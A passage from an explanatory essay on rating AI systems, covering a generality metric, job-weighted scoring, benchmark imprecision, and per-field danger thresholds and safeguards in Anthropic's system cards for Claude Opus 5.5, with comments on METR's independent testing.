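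Dhar and colleagues add a measure of how success varies with difficulty, because two systems with the same average can fail on very different tasks. For each difficulty level, they square its distance from the system's average and multiply the result by the success rate at that level. The spread is the square root of the sum of these products, and generality is 1 divided by the spread. Three invented systems show that the formula needs improvement.

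| Tasks the system solves | Generality |
| --- | --- |
| Everything up to difficulty 2 | 1.22 |
| Everything up to difficulty 8 | 0.15 |
| Only tasks between difficulties 4 and 6 | 1.22 |

The system that solves everything up to difficulty 8 is the most capable, but it gets by far the lowest rating. The last system ties for the highest rating even though it fails every easy task, which is the kind of unevenness the measure should penalise. The plain average over stated tasks is the more useful part of the proposal, because readers can at least see which tasks the composite covers.

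### Weights for a particular job

Someone choosing a system for a job can weight each ability by its share of the work. Suppose one system scores 80 for coding and 50 for reading charts, and another scores 65 and 75. If coding has weight w and reading charts has weight 1 − w, the first system is ahead when 80w + 50(1 − w) > 65w + 75(1 − w), or when w is above 0.625. A buyer who can't say exactly how much coding matters may still know that it is less than 60% of the work, which is enough to choose the second system.

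A buyer can also combine the two kinds of rule by first excluding any system that scores below a minimum on an ability the job requires, then ranking the rest by weighted score.

Published scores may be too imprecise for close decisions. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 scores 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, above the 66.4% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, it scores two points below Opus 5.5. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, which express the chance that one competitor beats another. If the two points are Elo points, Opus 5.5 would win about 50.3% of direct comparisons. Hardly anyone would notice that difference, but it is the only reason Sonnet 5.5 doesn't match or beat Opus 5.5 on both tests.

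Anthropic nevertheless recommends Opus 5.5 for complex work that needs careful judgement, and Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday tasks. A buyer wouldn't reach that conclusion from those two scores alone. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic warns that small differences in benchmark scores no longer reliably match differences in real use.

A trial on the buyer's own work is better evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a Deloitte executive who compared two models on known bugs in the firm's code. Opus 5.5 found 72% of them at its lowest effort setting, while its predecessor, Opus 5, found 56% at high effort. An early customer is hardly a neutral source, but other firms could easily copy the method.

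### Separate thresholds for dangerous abilities

Averages are unsuitable for judging danger. Being bad at music would lower a system's average, but it wouldn't make the system any less able to help someone make a biological weapon. Each dangerous ability needs its own threshold, and crossing any one should require safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model, follows this approach.

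| Field | Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Has reached the CB-1 level, which concerns making known weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones |
| AI research | Far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, with no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI |
| Cybersecurity | At least as good as Claude Mythos 5.1 on every test reported, with no sign that it can develop novel offensive capabilities |

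Anthropic also uses a non-compensatory rule within biology. It kept Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because the model still had several weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. That reasoning is sound only if the user can't make up for the weaknesses. A skilled biologist might be able to correct the model's mistakes, and then its strengths would matter more than its failures.

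A general index can miss these differences. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, the earlier Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, slightly above Claude Fable 5 at 161. But Opus 5 was worse than Claude Mythos 5 at combining software flaws into an attack, partly because Anthropic had chosen not to train it on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions of Mythos and Fable explains that the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. A regulator with only the index would have judged Opus 5 and Fable 5 about equally dangerous with their safeguards removed.

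The safeguards also differ by field. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic has separate access programmes for verified security professionals and for biological research. Sonnet 5.5 was the first model in its line to launch with cyber safeguards like those on Anthropic's most capable models, because its cybersecurity skills roughly matched those of Opus 5.

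Most of these judgements come from the company that sells the model. METR (2026) independently tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days to see whether it could dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. But METR says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication.
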